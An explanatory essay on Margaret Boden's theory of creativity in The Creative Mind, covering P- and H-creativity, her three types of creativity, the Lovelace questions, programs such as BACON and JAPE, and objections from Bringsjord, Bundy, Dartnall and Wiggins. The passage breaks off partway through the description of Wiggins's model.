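# Margaret Boden's "The Creative Mind" and the theory of P- and H-creativity

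## What the book claims about new ideas

*The Creative Mind: Myths and Mechanisms* is a book by the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (1936–2025) about how people come up with new ideas. Boden treats creativity as a part of ordinary intelligence that everyone has to some degree, and she uses concepts from artificial intelligence (AI) to describe the thinking behind it. She separates ideas that are new to one person from ideas that are new in history. She also distinguishes three kinds of creative thinking, which combine existing ideas, explore an existing style of thought, or change the style itself.

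Boden studied medicine and then philosophy at Cambridge. She planned to go into psychiatry but took a philosophy post at Birmingham instead. In *A Polymath at Play*, a 2014 interview in the American Journal of Play, she recalled picking up *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, by the psychologist George Miller, in a bookshop when she arrived at Harvard. Miller tried to apply the idea of a computer program to the whole of psychology, and Boden said the book changed her life. She worked at the University of Sussex from 1965 and became founding dean of its School of Cognitive and Computing Sciences in 1987.

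*The Creative Mind* appeared in 1990, with a second edition in 2004. Dartnall noted in a review, *Conceptual Spaces and Creative Minds* (2005), that the second edition added a ten-page introduction to the theory and a seventeen-page epilogue on newer programs. The main text is nearly the same, apart from an added passage on COPYCAT, Douglas Hofstadter's program for making analogies. In the new preface, Boden (2004) wrote that her views on what creativity is had basically not changed. She left out her replies to critics because the book was for a general audience. Dartnall thought this a lost opportunity, since the replies might have clarified what she means by a "conceptual space".

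### The puzzle

According to the dictionary, to create is to form something out of nothing, and no craftsman or engineer has ever done that. Defining creativity as "the production of new ideas" does not help much, because if the thoughts that came before an idea resembled it, the idea was not really new, and if they did not, it is hard to see how the idea could have come from them. Boden says this leaves a choice between denying that creativity exists and treating it as magic. She thinks that two popular views treat it as magic. Those she calls inspirationists credit a divine source, as Plato did for poets. Romantics credit a rare inborn talent and say little about how it works.

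Many writers have said that a new idea is a new combination of old ones. The mathematicians Jacques Hadamard and Henri Poincaré both held this view, and the writer Arthur Koestler built a theory of creativity on the joining of unrelated ideas. Boden accepts it for some cases, such as Gerard Manley Hopkins calling thrushes' eggs "little low heavens". But she objects that it explains only the surprise people feel at an unlikely event. Some ideas surprise people because they seem to have been impossible before, and a theory of combinations gives no way to distinguish ideas that *could not* have occurred before from those that simply *did not*.

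When Boden says that a creative idea could not have arisen before, she means that the existing *generative rules* could not produce it. These are rules that produce every item of a certain kind, as the grammar of a language produces its sentences. The impossibility cannot be a matter of dates, as the case of the astronomer Johannes Kepler shows. He thought of elliptical orbits, dismissed the notion as "a cartload of dung", and only later saw the importance of an idea he had already had. Boden's example of mere novelty is the remark that thirty-three blind purple-spotted giant hedgehogs live in the Tower of London. Probably nobody had made it before, but any speaker of English could have, since the grammar that produces everyday sentences produces this one too.

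A rule can describe a result without being the procedure that produced it. The series 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 fits both the rule "square each number in turn" and the rule "add up the odd numbers, one more each time" (1, then 1 + 3, then 1 + 3 + 5). The rules are mathematically equivalent, but a person who writes the series down may follow only one of them. Boden uses this difference to separate two questions. The first is whether an idea is creative, which depends on whether the old rules, taken as a description, already cover it. The second is how the idea came about, which depends on the steps that somebody's mind actually took.

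So an idea is impossible only relative to a chosen set of rules. Boden once jabbed a pencil into a dictionary with her eyes shut and got a string of words beginning "priest conspiration sprug". English grammar cannot produce that string, yet nobody would call it creative. She could have made it at any time with a randomising game she had known since childhood, and it is no use to anyone. Falling outside a set of rules is therefore not enough to make an idea creative, and the definition of creativity must also require some value.

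### New, surprising and valuable

In the 2004 introduction, which she also published separately as *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004), Boden defines a creative idea or made object as one that is new, surprising and valuable. Scientific theories, paintings, recipes, jokes and vacuum cleaners can all qualify. She prefers to ask how creative an idea is, and in what way, rather than whether it is creative at all. She does not try to define value. Because values differ between cultures and change with fashion (her example is the beehive hairdo), she thinks many arguments about creativity are really arguments about value.

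"New" is easier to define, and Boden gives it two meanings. Suppose that a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* compares the healing power of sleep with someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve, an image Shakespeare used in the play. If an adult had steered the conversation and fed her parts of the image, one might hesitate to give her much credit. Otherwise, Boden says, the remark is truly imaginative. The girl's idea is *P-creative* (P for psychological), which means it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it. It is not *H-creative* (H for historical), because an H-creative idea is one that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had before.

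H-creativity is a special case of P-creativity. An idea that is new to humanity must also be new to the person who first has it, but the reverse does not hold, as the girl shows. H-creativity adds the condition that nobody else has had the idea before, which need not make any difference to what happens in the thinker's head. If somebody found a lost manuscript that was written before *Macbeth* and contained the sleep-and-knitting image, Shakespeare's line would no longer count as H-creative, but the mental process that led to it would not have changed.

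This is why Boden thinks that psychology has to explain P-creativity first. She also says that there can be no psychological explanation of H-creativity as such, because which ideas survive and who gets the credit depends on history. Gregor Mendel's report of his experiments on inheritance lay unread for decades in an obscure botanical journal. One literary critic has argued that Shakespeare was no better than his contemporary Thomas Middleton, and is more famous partly because he wrote mostly for one company, which had a commercial reason to print his plays together. Boden grants that such things affect reputations, but she does not accept that the two men therefore wrote equally well.

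Boden argues that P-creativity also matters when people judge one another. In 1934 Alan Turing, later a founder of computer science, applied for a fellowship at King's College, Cambridge, with a dissertation that refined a known theorem in statistics. The referees pointed out that a Scandinavian mathematician had just published the same refinement, which Turing could not have seen. King's elected him anyway. Boden defends the decision on the grounds that Turing was likely to keep having P-creative ideas, some of which might turn out to be H-creative. She acknowledges that P-creativity was not the only consideration, since it counted in Turing's favour that only one person had anticipated him, and only recently.

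Boden's definition leaves open whether a person creates an idea by merely having it or must also recognise its value. She thinks either answer is defensible and does not choose. The choice affects who gets credit. Copernicus considered elliptical orbits before Kepler and rejected them. If having the idea is enough, Kepler was P-creative when he first dismissed it as a "cartload of dung", but he was never H-creative, because Copernicus had already had the idea. If the thinker must also recognise the idea's importance, Kepler was both P- and H-creative, and Copernicus was neither.

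### Three surprises, three types

"Surprising" has three meanings in the theory, and each goes with a type of creativity.

An idea may surprise us because it is unlikely, as when a hundred-to-one outsider wins the Derby. Boden links this kind of surprise to *combinational creativity*, which combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. For example, cartoonists used to draw Ken Livingstone, the first elected Mayor of London, as a newt, and the joke worked on readers who knew that he kept newts. Boden insists that a random combination of two ideas is worth keeping only if some intelligible path connects them. Both the thinker and the audience need a large store of knowledge to find that path.

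The other two types depend on a *conceptual space*, which Boden defines as a structured style of thought that a person usually picks up from a culture or peer group. Examples include sonnets, tonal music, a branch of chemistry and *nouvelle cuisine*. In the lecture *Creativity*, Boden (1994) describes a space as a set of constraints that guide the generation of ideas, and argues that without constraints there would be no style to be creative in. A space contains everything its rules allow, including what nobody has yet thought of. In a small space such as noughts and crosses, people have already made every possible move countless times. Chess also has a finite number of possible moves, but the number is so large that a player can still find something new without changing the rules.

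*Exploratory creativity* means finding a new idea within a familiar style. The idea is surprising because it was available all along. Boden compares this to a drive in the country with a road map. A driver who leaves the motorway for a small road may find a village that was always on the map but that the driver had never noticed. In the American Journal of Play interview, Boden guessed that exploration makes up 97 per cent or more of what professional artists and scientists produce. She also thought that people need long practice in a style before they can see its limits.

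The third kind of surprise is astonishment at an idea that seems impossible. It comes from *transformational creativity*, in which someone changes or drops a rule of the space. Boden deliberately limits her comparison with driving here, since thinkers can redraw the map in a way that motorists cannot. She calls small changes *tweaking* and likens them to roof extensions on the village cottages, which leave the road map as it was. Transformation is like re-routing the motorway. Geometers transformed a space when they dropped Euclid's last axiom and arrived at geometries his rules exclude. In Boden's favourite example, the chemist August Kekulé did so by treating the benzene molecule as a ring.

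In the lecture, Boden explains that the new idea is impossible within the old space but possible for the thinker's mind as a whole, which can alter spaces by, for example, dropping, reversing or repeating a constraint. She also admits that the line between exploring a space and transforming it is not always clear. A neo-Palladian villa with semicircular window bays still looks Palladian, although Palladio used virtually no curves, and she counts it as a tweak. Much of the theory's precision depends on identifying which rules of a style are fundamental, and in this example that judgment relies on a trained eye.

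### Two types or three

The scheme of three types comes from the 2004 introduction. Ten years earlier, in *Précis of The creative mind*, Boden (1994) named only two broad types. "Improbabilist" creativity is combination, while "impossibilist" creativity covers the mapping, exploration and transformation of conceptual spaces. But the 1990 preface, reprinted in the second edition, already describes creativity as sometimes the combination of familiar ideas, and in other cases "the exploration – and sometimes the transformation" of conceptual spaces. So Boden changed how she counted the types without changing the underlying ideas.

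The recount did fix a problem with the two-way split, which puts exploration among the "impossibilist" kinds even though an idea that somebody finds by exploring was possible from the start. The book's third chapter is stricter still. It calls an idea "merely novel" if the same rules that produce familiar ideas can produce it, and reserves "creative" for an idea they cannot produce. The University of Sussex's lecture notes *Generative Creativity* quote the 1990 version of that passage as saying "genuinely original, or creative", where the 2004 text has "radically original". The 2004 text also limits the next sentence to creativity "in the non-combinational sense", a phrase missing from the notes' 1990 quotation.

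Taken literally, the passage implies that no new sonnet that keeps to the sonnet form is creative. Many readers took it as Boden's definition, although, according to the University of Sussex's *Difficulties with Boden's distinction*, she never meant it as one. Her treatment of Mozart supports the milder reading, because it counts exploring existing rules as creative. In the tenth chapter, she reports some musicians' view that Haydn challenged the rules of music more than Mozart did, and concludes that, if so, Mozart was H-creative mainly by exploring those rules to their limits.

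### The Lovelace questions

In the nineteenth century, Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's proposed mechanical computer had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Boden thinks readers are often too quick to treat this as the end of any discussion of computers and creativity, and she divides the matter into four "Lovelace questions". According to *Creative computing*, a profile in Times Higher Education, she did so partly to avoid putting critics off on the first page.

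The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord challenged Boden's answers most sharply, in a 1994 commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*.

| Lovelace question | Boden | Bringsjord |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can computational ideas help us understand how human creativity is possible? | Yes | No, not really |
| 2. Could computers ever do things that at least appear to be creative? | Yes, with reservations | Yes, obviously |
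| 3. Could a computer ever appear to recognise creativity? | Yes, with reservations | Yes, obviously |
| 4. Could computers ever really be creative? | Probably not | No |

In the book, Boden answers both the second and third questions with a plain "Yes", but she adds reservations, and Bringsjord calls each answer "a guarded yes". She writes that some existing programs *arguably* appear creative and that none *unarguably* does. On the third question, she reasons that a computer able to appear creative must be able to judge its own output to some extent. She did not believe, however, that anyone would in practice build the program Turing had imagined, which could discuss why nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Her "yes" in principle still holds, but her doubt about practice is out of date because language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, now hold conversations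 of that kind.

Her book is mainly about the first question. She calls the fourth the least important for her purposes and holds that answering "no" to it would not change her answers to the other three. Bringsjord disagrees. His argument starts from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols and gives sensible replies without understanding them. Searle concludes that running a program never amounts to understanding. If this is why computers cannot really be creative, Bringsjord argues, then the "no" to the fourth question also undermines Boden's answer to the first. Computational psychology explains the mind in terms of such programs, and shuffling meaningless symbols seems unlikely to reveal how *Hamlet* came to be. He adds that Boden concedes part of this, since she says that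 Searle would answer the first question with something like "perhaps, but not at a fundamental level".

Boden's concession is limited to where Searle's premises lead, and she does not base her own "probably not" on them. She describes the fourth question as one of metaphysics and morals. Part of this question is whether people would choose to give a machine that met every scientific test of creative intelligence the respect they give one another. Someone can refuse that respect and still learn from the machine how a melody might be put together. Boden later agreed, in *State of the art* (2000), that computers are not really creative, and said that the matter has nothing to do with the psychology of creativity. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she called it a philosophical question with no clear answer.

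Her other reason is that the first question is about computational *concepts* rather than computers. A computation can run in brain tissue as well as in silicon. If a program improvises acceptable jazz, then processes of that kind are enough for acceptable jazz, and a brain could be using them. We need evidence about people to know whether it does. Boden cites the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, who argued that musicians cannot be improvising melodies from a many-layered grammar, because human short-term memory is too small to hold it. He could test this computational theory without deciding whether a computer is really creative.

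Bringsjord accepts that Boden may have refuted the Chinese Room argument, but still argues that no computer can be creative, because creativity requires consciousness and no computer could be conscious. Bringsjord's reason for the first claim is that novelists must take up their characters' points of view, which they can do only if they have a point of view themselves. Bringsjord had also spent three years leading a funded attempt to build a storytelling program with the techniques Boden favours, and concluded that they would not work. That experience is weak evidence about consciousness, because a machine's failure to write admirable novels need not come from a lack of consciousness. Bringsjord's own answer to the second question is that a machine could in principle write them without being conscious.

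The argument itself is harder to set aside than the Chinese Room. If creativity does require consciousness, and computational ideas cannot account for consciousness, then Boden's theory leaves out a necessary part of its subject. Even then, Bringsjord's answer, "No, not really", would not follow. The first question asks only whether computational ideas can *help*, and an account of how a writer organises a plot or a chemist searches for a structure would help even if it left out what having the idea is like. The greatest loss would concern value, which Boden makes part of the definition. If valuing an idea takes a conscious mind, her theory could describe how new ideas arise without explaining how anyone comes to care about them. Other computer scientists were less worried. In *What is the difference between real creativity and mere novelty?*, a commentary in the same journal issue, Bundy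 (1994) wholeheartedly supported the claim that scientists can understand creativity in computational terms, but criticised Boden's way of telling creative ideas from merely new ones.

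## The historical cases and computer programs offered as evidence

Boden illustrates transformation with episodes from the history of science and art. She also uses computer programs to illustrate all three types of creativity, which let a researcher run a set of rules and see the results. Most of these programs date from the 1970s to the 1990s. They are useful here as tests of her ideas about rules, but they don't show what computers can do now.

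### Transformation in chemistry and music

In Boden's account, chemists before Kekulé assumed that the carbon atoms in organic molecules formed open strings, which meant benzene could not be a ring. Kekulé turned the open curve into a closed one. This change settled the structure of benzene and opened up the chemistry of its many derivatives and of other ring molecules. Historical evidence supports the second point. The historian Rocke reports in *It Began with a Daydream* (2015) that Kekulé called the theory "an inexhaustible treasure trove" in a letter to a friend in April 1865. By the early twentieth century, the large majority of known chemical substances were aromatic, meaning they belonged to the benzene family.

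The claim that a ring was impossible before Kekulé is weaker. Archibald Couper had proposed two ring-shaped molecules in 1858, although neither was aromatic and both contained atoms other than carbon in the ring. In 1861 Joseph Loschmidt discussed a ring of three carbon atoms and mentioned a structure for benzene made of several such rings, but thought chemists knew too little to decide on a structure. Kekulé had read both papers. Rocke also points out that anyone who assumed carbon forms four bonds and hydrogen one could draw more than 200 structures for benzene's formula, C₆H₆. Kekulé's ring is one of them. If the generative rules were only the rules about bonds, the ring was already inside the space and Kekulé found it by exploring. It lay outside only if "carbon atoms form open strings" was also a rule, and Couper and Loschmidt evidently did not treat it as one.

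Drawing a closed string was easy, but Kekulé made the drawing valuable by supporting it with evidence. In 1861 and 1862 chemists thought that benzene itself came in two forms, which would have ruled out the ring, but work over the next two years corrected this. By 1864 it appeared that benzene with one hydrogen atom replaced existed in only one form, and benzene with two replaced existed in three. A symmetrical ring of six carbon atoms explains these numbers. All six positions are alike, so it makes no difference where the first replacement goes, and the second can then be next to it, one place further on, or opposite. Rocke credits Kekulé with the first attempt at a solid empirical case for any particular structure of benzene.

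The famous story about the discovery leaves all this out. At a celebration in Berlin in 1890, Kekulé described dozing by the fire in Ghent, probably in early 1862, and seeing atoms twist like snakes until one snake seized its own tail. Ball (2015), in *Chemistry in soft focus*, notes that this closely resembles Kekulé's story of an earlier vision on a London bus, and suggests that Kekulé may have known that people remember a good story. He also cites the chemist John Wotiz's remark that nobody has to give footnotes for a dream. According to Linda Hall Library's *August Kekulé*, most historians see no reason to doubt the account. Rocke trusts Kekulé's sincerity, partly because nobody had challenged Kekulé's priority by 1890, so he had no need to invent a story to defend it against a rival. But Rocke grants that the memory could be wrong, and that the earlier ring structures may have prompted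 the image, perhaps unconsciously.

Boden's description of the change from string to ring rests on published chemistry, so it would hold even if Kekulé had made up the dream. But an explanation of how his mind made the change depends on the dream having happened, because there is little other evidence.

Her main musical example is Arnold Schoenberg. A tonal piece has a home key, which it may leave but must return to. Boden describes how composers after the Renaissance made more and more daring excursions from the home key, until Schoenberg dropped the requirement altogether and moved into atonal music. The rule is easier to identify here than in Kekulé's case. But in her account composers had been weakening it for generations, so the final step looks much larger compared with early tonal music than with the pieces just before it. Boden writes that the person who took it "happened to be Schoenberg".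 The example shows that one can describe a change of style as the loss of a rule, but Boden offers no letters or sketches to show that Schoenberg thought of it that way.

### Exploration in architecture

Frank Lloyd Wright designed about forty Prairie Houses, open-plan homes that mostly differ from one another yet plainly belong together. A leading expert on Wright called their balance "occult". In 1981 Koning and Eizenberg published a "grammar" for the houses, a set of rules that anyone can follow with pencil and paper to join rectangular blocks. Boden reports that the grammar generates Wright's own designs and also new ones that informed viewers accept as Prairie Houses.

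The rules apply in a set order. A designer has to decide on the fireplaces early, because other decisions depend on them. Balconies come very late, when they can no longer affect the house as a whole. Boden uses this order to measure how deep a change goes. Adding a balcony is superficial, while adding a fireplace alters the entire structure, although the result is still a Prairie House if it follows the grammar. This improves the theory, which otherwise relies on trained observers to judge which rules of a style are fundamental. However, the measure depends on having the right grammar. Two sets of rules can produce the same houses, just as two rules can produce the same series of square numbers, and they might deal with the fireplace at different stages.

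A similar project concerns the villas of the sixteenth-century architect Andrea Palladio. Besides his buildings and drawings, Palladio left some brief comments on how he worked, for instance that he divided rectangles with a vertical or a horizontal line. These did not settle which rules he followed, and historians of art have long argued over them. In 1992 Hersey and Freedman published a program that draws both plans and façades. Boden tests whether it can produce designs that Palladio actually made, or come close to them, produce new designs that he might have made, and avoid those that he would not have made.

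The third test is needed because a program that drew every possible arrangement of rectangles would pass the other two. Early versions of the program sometimes failed it, and so did Palladio's human imitators. Boden's examples of un-Palladian features include internal corridors, long thin rooms, too many windowless rooms and a largest room that lies off the central axis. Lord Burlington, whose houses people call Palladian, often used rectangular bays that Palladio would not have allowed. Other features remain debatable, such as cylindrical rooms, which Palladio almost never built.

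Boden admits that the second and third tests call for aesthetic judgment. The first is easy to pass if the programmers took their rules from the same villas the program must reproduce. Deriving the rules from half of the villas and checking them against the rest would be a harder test. Even so, the two projects show that people can write down much of a style that experts had recognised only by intuition, and that the written rules lead to new examples of it.

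### BACON and the laws of physics

BACON is a family of programs that find laws in tables of measurements. Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University began developing it in the mid-1970s. They gave the programs data from scientists' centuries-old notebooks, at first cleaned up and later with the original errors. The programs arrived at Boyle's law, Ohm's law, Kepler's third law and several others. As Boden explains, the programs looked for the simplest relationship first. They tried a ratio or a product only if they found no constant and no straight line.

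Kepler's third law shows how much such a procedure can achieve. It relates a planet's average distance from the sun (D) to the time it takes to complete one orbit (P). The table gives both as multiples of the Earth's values.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

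D and P rise together, but not in a straight line, so the next step is to try their ratio. D/P falls as the distance grows. Multiplying it by D gives D²/P, which rises. Multiplying these two ratios gives D³/P², which is the same for every planet. This is Kepler's law that the cube of the distance is proportional to the square of the time.

Kepler published his third law of planetary motion in 1619, so BACON's rediscovery of it was not H-creative. Boden counts it as P-creative because the law was new to the program, which had to find it in the data. A few of BACON's results were also historically new, including a more general version of Black's law of heat.

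Critics such as Douglas Hofstadter objected to naming the programs after great scientists. Boden accepts their main point, that the programmers had "spoon-fed" BACON the relevant questions by telling it to look for mathematical relationships. The breakthrough for Galileo and those who followed was to ask whether events in nature obey mathematical patterns at all, and in Boden's view this was the step that transformed physics. BACON is good evidence that finding a formula can take little more than orderly trial and error once somebody has posed the problem, but it offers no evidence about how anyone comes to pose such a problem.

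### Combination in puns

Boden's main example of combination by computer is JAPE, a program that Kim Binsted wrote at the University of Edinburgh in the 1990s. In 2004 she called it the best example so far. JAPE makes riddles such as "What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer." It draws on a network of over 30,000 units, based on a database that links words by meaning. The programmers added information about spelling, sound, grammar and syllables.

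*Machine humour* (Binsted, 1996) describes how JAPE builds a riddle. The program starts with a *schema*, a pattern that certain words must fit. For this riddle, the schema calls for a familiar phrase ("serial killer") and a word that sounds like the first part of it ("cereal"). The program then describes the invented phrase, "cereal killer", using the facts that a killer is a murderer and that cereal has fibre. Finally, a template turns the description into a question and an answer. Only the schemata are specific to humour. The same templates could also ask what you get when you cross a horse with a donkey, and answer "a mule". *The JAPE riddle generator* (Ritchie, 2003) reports fifteen schemata in a later version, all written by hand.

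At a science festival in Edinburgh, Binsted tested the riddles on 122 children, most of them aged eight to eleven. The children heard JAPE's riddles mixed with human ones and with texts that were not jokes, and nobody told them that a computer had written some of the material. On average, 60 per cent of the children judged a JAPE text to be a joke, compared with 81 per cent for human riddles and between 20 and 23 per cent for the non-jokes. When children judged a text to be a joke, they rated JAPE's an average of 3.14 out of 5 for funniness and the human ones 3.57.

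This is stronger evidence than Boden has for most of her programs, because the judges were outsiders and had non-jokes for comparison. It is less clear that JAPE is a pure case of combination, since Boden notes that its jokes follow strict rules of structure. The schemata fix in advance which riddles are possible, much as a grammar for house designs fixes which houses are possible, so JAPE also explores a small conceptual space. Its programmers had also decided beforehand what makes a pairing of words worthwhile. Boden blames the weakness of the jokes on the program's limited and rather boring associations, whereas people often joke about the previous day's events. *Construction of a Pun Generator* describes STANDUP, a larger program inspired by JAPE, which lets children with communication disabilities practise their language skills by making puns.

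### Programs that change their own rules

Boden turns to *genetic algorithms* for examples of transformation by computer. A genetic algorithm makes random changes to rules or designs, keeps the best results and repeats the process. Both of her main examples produce images, and a person picks the best ones.

The sculptor William Latham started in 1983 with a system for drawing by hand that changed simple shapes, such as cones and spheres, step by step. From 1987 Latham worked with the mathematician Stephen Todd at an IBM laboratory in Winchester. Their program FormGrow built three-dimensional forms with horns and tendrils, and a second program, Mutator, varied the "genes" of a form to produce offspring for Latham to choose from. Lambert, Latham and Fol Leymarie (2013), in *The Emergence and Growth of Evolutionary Art*, explain that Latham's decisions about style went into the core of the program,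 so every image bears the artist's imprint. Boden says this is because the algorithm can change only superficial parts of the code, such as numbers, so the program only tweaks the forms, however different the last image looks from the first. Code for a whirly shape can become code for a very whirly shape, but not for a rectangle.

Karl Sims (1991) tried both a limited and an open-ended method in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*. He first grew plants from a set of 21 numbers, and pointed out that no new rule can appear when the set of numbers is fixed. The other method evolves formulas that give a colour for each point (x, y) of an image. A mutation can change a formula's structure as well as its numbers. For example, *x* can become *x* × 0.3, and one formula can end up inside another. The user picks one or two images from a grid, and the program breeds the next set from them.

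The offspring can look nothing like their parents. Boden accepts that these are transformed images but doubts that they are transformed styles, because a style is a pattern that an artist keeps up over time. People who try to steer the program towards certain colours or shapes soon find that unwanted features appear. Sims's description is somewhat more favourable. The program reduces the chance of a mutation at each point of a long formula, which keeps the images fairly stable, and Sims thought that users could select towards a goal. Boden suggests letting a program nest formulas only rarely, so that it would explore one style for a while before jumping to another.

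She also warns against calling Sims's program the more creative of the two, since Latham deliberately limited his so that he could explore one style with discipline. The two programs show that it is easy to make a computer change its own rules. Deciding which changes are worth keeping is difficult, and in both cases people did it. Since Boden's definition of creativity includes value, neither program is creative in her full sense without its user.

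### The circuit that became a radio

Sims's formulas can grow indefinitely, but they always consist of functions from a list Sims supplied. Critics such as Howard Pattee and Peter Cariani thought this kind of limit was unavoidable. Boden reports their argument that a program can evolve a better version of a sensor it already has but can never evolve the first one. The first light sensor in biology arose when a bodily change happened to make an organism sensitive to light that was already there. An eye will never emerge in a simulation unless the programmer has included light.

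An experiment at the University of Sussex produced a counterexample by accident. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a genetic algorithm that connected ten transistors through a board of switches and tested each circuit in real hardware. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit with a steadily alternating output, that would run at 25,000 cycles per second without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. Working oscillators hardly ever arise by chance, so the scoring also rewarded a large output, even if it was noise, to get the process started. Ten of the twenty runs succeeded. But some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily, because they amplified radio waves from nearby computers, with the metal tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial.

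Boden presents the radio as an example of what the critics said could happen only in biology, and it does answer them for machines that interact physically with the world. Her retelling needs some correction. She says the radio depended on the order in which the switches were set and on a soldering iron plugged in nearby, but in Bird and Layzell's paper those accidents affected some of the working oscillators instead. Bird and Layzell also call their radio only the second device of its kind, after one Gordon Pask made in 1958. Pask grew iron threads in a chemical solution and supplied extra current as a reward until the threads could distinguish a tone of 50 cycles per second from one of 100.

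The objection holds for pure software. Bird and Layzell agree with the critics that anyone who writes a simulation has to specify beforehand how the environment can affect a sensor, which makes a truly new sensor practically impossible. Boden concedes that the critics may be right about simulations, and doubts that anyone could reliably evolve a new sensor on purpose even in hardware. Whether the radio meets her own definition of a creative product is also debatable. It was new and surprising, but it was useless as an oscillator and scored well only because of a loophole in the scoring. Its value lay in how the researchers interpreted it afterwards.

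As with the improvised jazz, a program that produces puns or villas shows only that a process of that kind *could* produce them. Boden grants that it is not always easy to tell whether such processes are "actually implemented in human heads". A historian would need Wright's preliminary sketches to find out whether he decided on the fireplaces first, because the finished houses fit the grammar either way.

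## Objections and attempts to make the theory exact

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* (1994) and *Artificial Intelligence* (1995) each published a set of reviews of *The Creative Mind* with replies from Boden. In *Modelling creativity* (1995), Boden grouped most of the later comments by subject, including the definition of creativity, the roles of social context and evaluation, and her treatment of music. The objections that shaped later work on the theory were about conceptual spaces. Reviewers asked what such a space consists of, and whether changing one really differs in kind from searching one.

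### Proofs found inside fixed rules

Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, took his test case from mathematics. At Argonne National Laboratory, Larry Wos and his co-workers had used automated theorem provers, first AURA and later OTTER, to settle open conjectures. Human mathematicians had suggested many of these, mostly in areas such as ternary Boolean algebra, where people have few intuitions about how a proof should go. The provers applied a standard method of inference to the axioms and the conjecture, with a few simple heuristics. They sometimes generated millions of intermediate formulas before finding a proof. Mathematics journals published some of the results.

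A search of this kind stays within the space that the axioms and the method of inference define, so by the book's strict wording, anything it finds is "merely novel". Yet people usually call it creative when a human mathematician proves an open conjecture, even though the proof often consists only of accepted steps of inference in a fixed theory. AI systems proved far more famous conjectures in 2026, but Wos's programs are a clearer test case because their method is so simple.

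As one remedy, Bundy considered adding a requirement of complexity. A new item from an existing space would count as creative if the space is large and complex and the item comes from a part that people have hardly explored. Boden already relied on something like this. She calls Dickens's "squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner" creative, although English grammar allows seven adjectives in a row and her definition therefore makes the phrase merely novel. She justifies the example by saying that nobody had explored that part of the space. Bundy objects that Boden describes such counterexamples without changing the thesis they contradict.

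Complexity matters for transformation too, because changing a mathematical theory is easy. Anyone can delete an axiom of group theory, a branch of algebra, or add a random formula as a new one. Most of the resulting theories would be worthless, so Boden's requirement of value would exclude them. But Bundy argues that even setting value aside, a simple change to an existing theory should count for less than a radical one.

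His most influential argument is that transformation is a kind of generation. A program can apply a grammar, or it can treat the grammar as data and rewrite it. The rules for rewriting form a "metagrammar", which might include "delete an old axiom" and "add a new one". Someone who applies these rules is generating new items, in this case grammars, from a fixed set of rules, which Boden calls mere novelty. If generating sentences from a grammar is not creative, Boden needs some further reason why generating grammars from a metagrammar should be.

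Boden later divided creativity into three types and classed proofs as exploratory, which answers the part of this objection that concerns proofs. It does not answer the argument that transformation is generation one level up.

Bundy also considered requiring self-reflection. Mathematicians think about which method of proof to use and sometimes invent a new one, and their colleagues often admire the new method more than the proof. In his own research on "proof plans", he represented this as a search through a space of methods. But he suspected that every attempt to define creativity in purely computational terms would fail, including his own. He thought that computation can explain creativity but that creativity is not "a natural computational kind", because people use the word for aspects of many different processes. If he is right, no formal model will match the everyday meaning of the word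 exactly, but one could still show whether exploring and transforming differ.

### Works that are not built from parts

Dartnall questioned whether the idea of a generative system fits art at all. In his 1994 commentary he wrote that Verdi's *Requiem* and *Hamlet* are not, in any significant sense, combinations of existing elements. The fact that the *Requiem* consists of notes and *Hamlet* of words does not explain why they are original or why they move people. Boden replied that she did not understand why he attributed the opposite view to her. Both works involve combinational thinking, which supplies the imagery and allusions, but she had said repeatedly that music and plots are complex structures that require exploration and transformation.

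Dartnall was not satisfied, because the reply does not identify the space. *Hamlet* belongs to the space that English grammar defines, and both of them agreed that this is uninformative. If the relevant space is a space of plots, he wanted to know what plots are made of and which rules join the pieces together. In 2005 he turned the complaint into an argument with four premises:

1. Exploratory and transformational creativity consist in exploring and transforming conceptual spaces.
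2. Generative systems produce these spaces.
3. A generative system combines basic elements according to rules.
4. Some creative works do not combine basic elements according to rules.

If the fourth premise is true, at least one of the others must be false. Dartnall supports it with examples of how people make things. A sculptor chisels a form out of marble, and a potter shapes a lump of clay. Someone who draws a face does not assemble it from a stock of eyes and noses, as the police do with an identikit. The curve of a cheekbone is a property of the cheekbone, and nobody could store it as a separate part. Dartnall thinks Boden cannot give up the first premise without giving up her theory, and that the second is a harmless definition, so she has to revise the third. He could not see what a generative system without basic elements would look like.

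Some of the programs Boden discusses suggest an answer. Sims grew plants from a set of 21 numbers, and Latham's program could make a shape more whirly by changing a number. Such a number sets a property of the whole form rather than being a part of it, much as the curve is a property of the cheekbone. Boden seems to have something like this in mind when she describes transformation as altering the "defining dimensions" of a style. The third premise is therefore too narrow, and the argument does not refute the theory. But Dartnall's question about *Hamlet* is still a good one, because showing that a space doesn't need basic elements does not tell us what the rules of a tragedy are.

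### Wiggins's model

The best-known attempt to make the theory precise is by Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*. Wiggins, a computer scientist then at Goldsmiths' College in London, noted that critics often dismissed Boden's account as vague. In his view, she had used the word "rules" for two different things: the rules that decide what belongs to a space, and the rules that somebody follows to find or make things in it. His model separates them. Its main parts are:

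- **U**, the universe of all possible concepts, whether complete or incomplete.
- **R**, the rules that decide which members of U belong to the conceptual space.
- **T**, the technique by which a particular creator gets from some concepts to others.
- **E**, the rules for judging how valuable a concept is.

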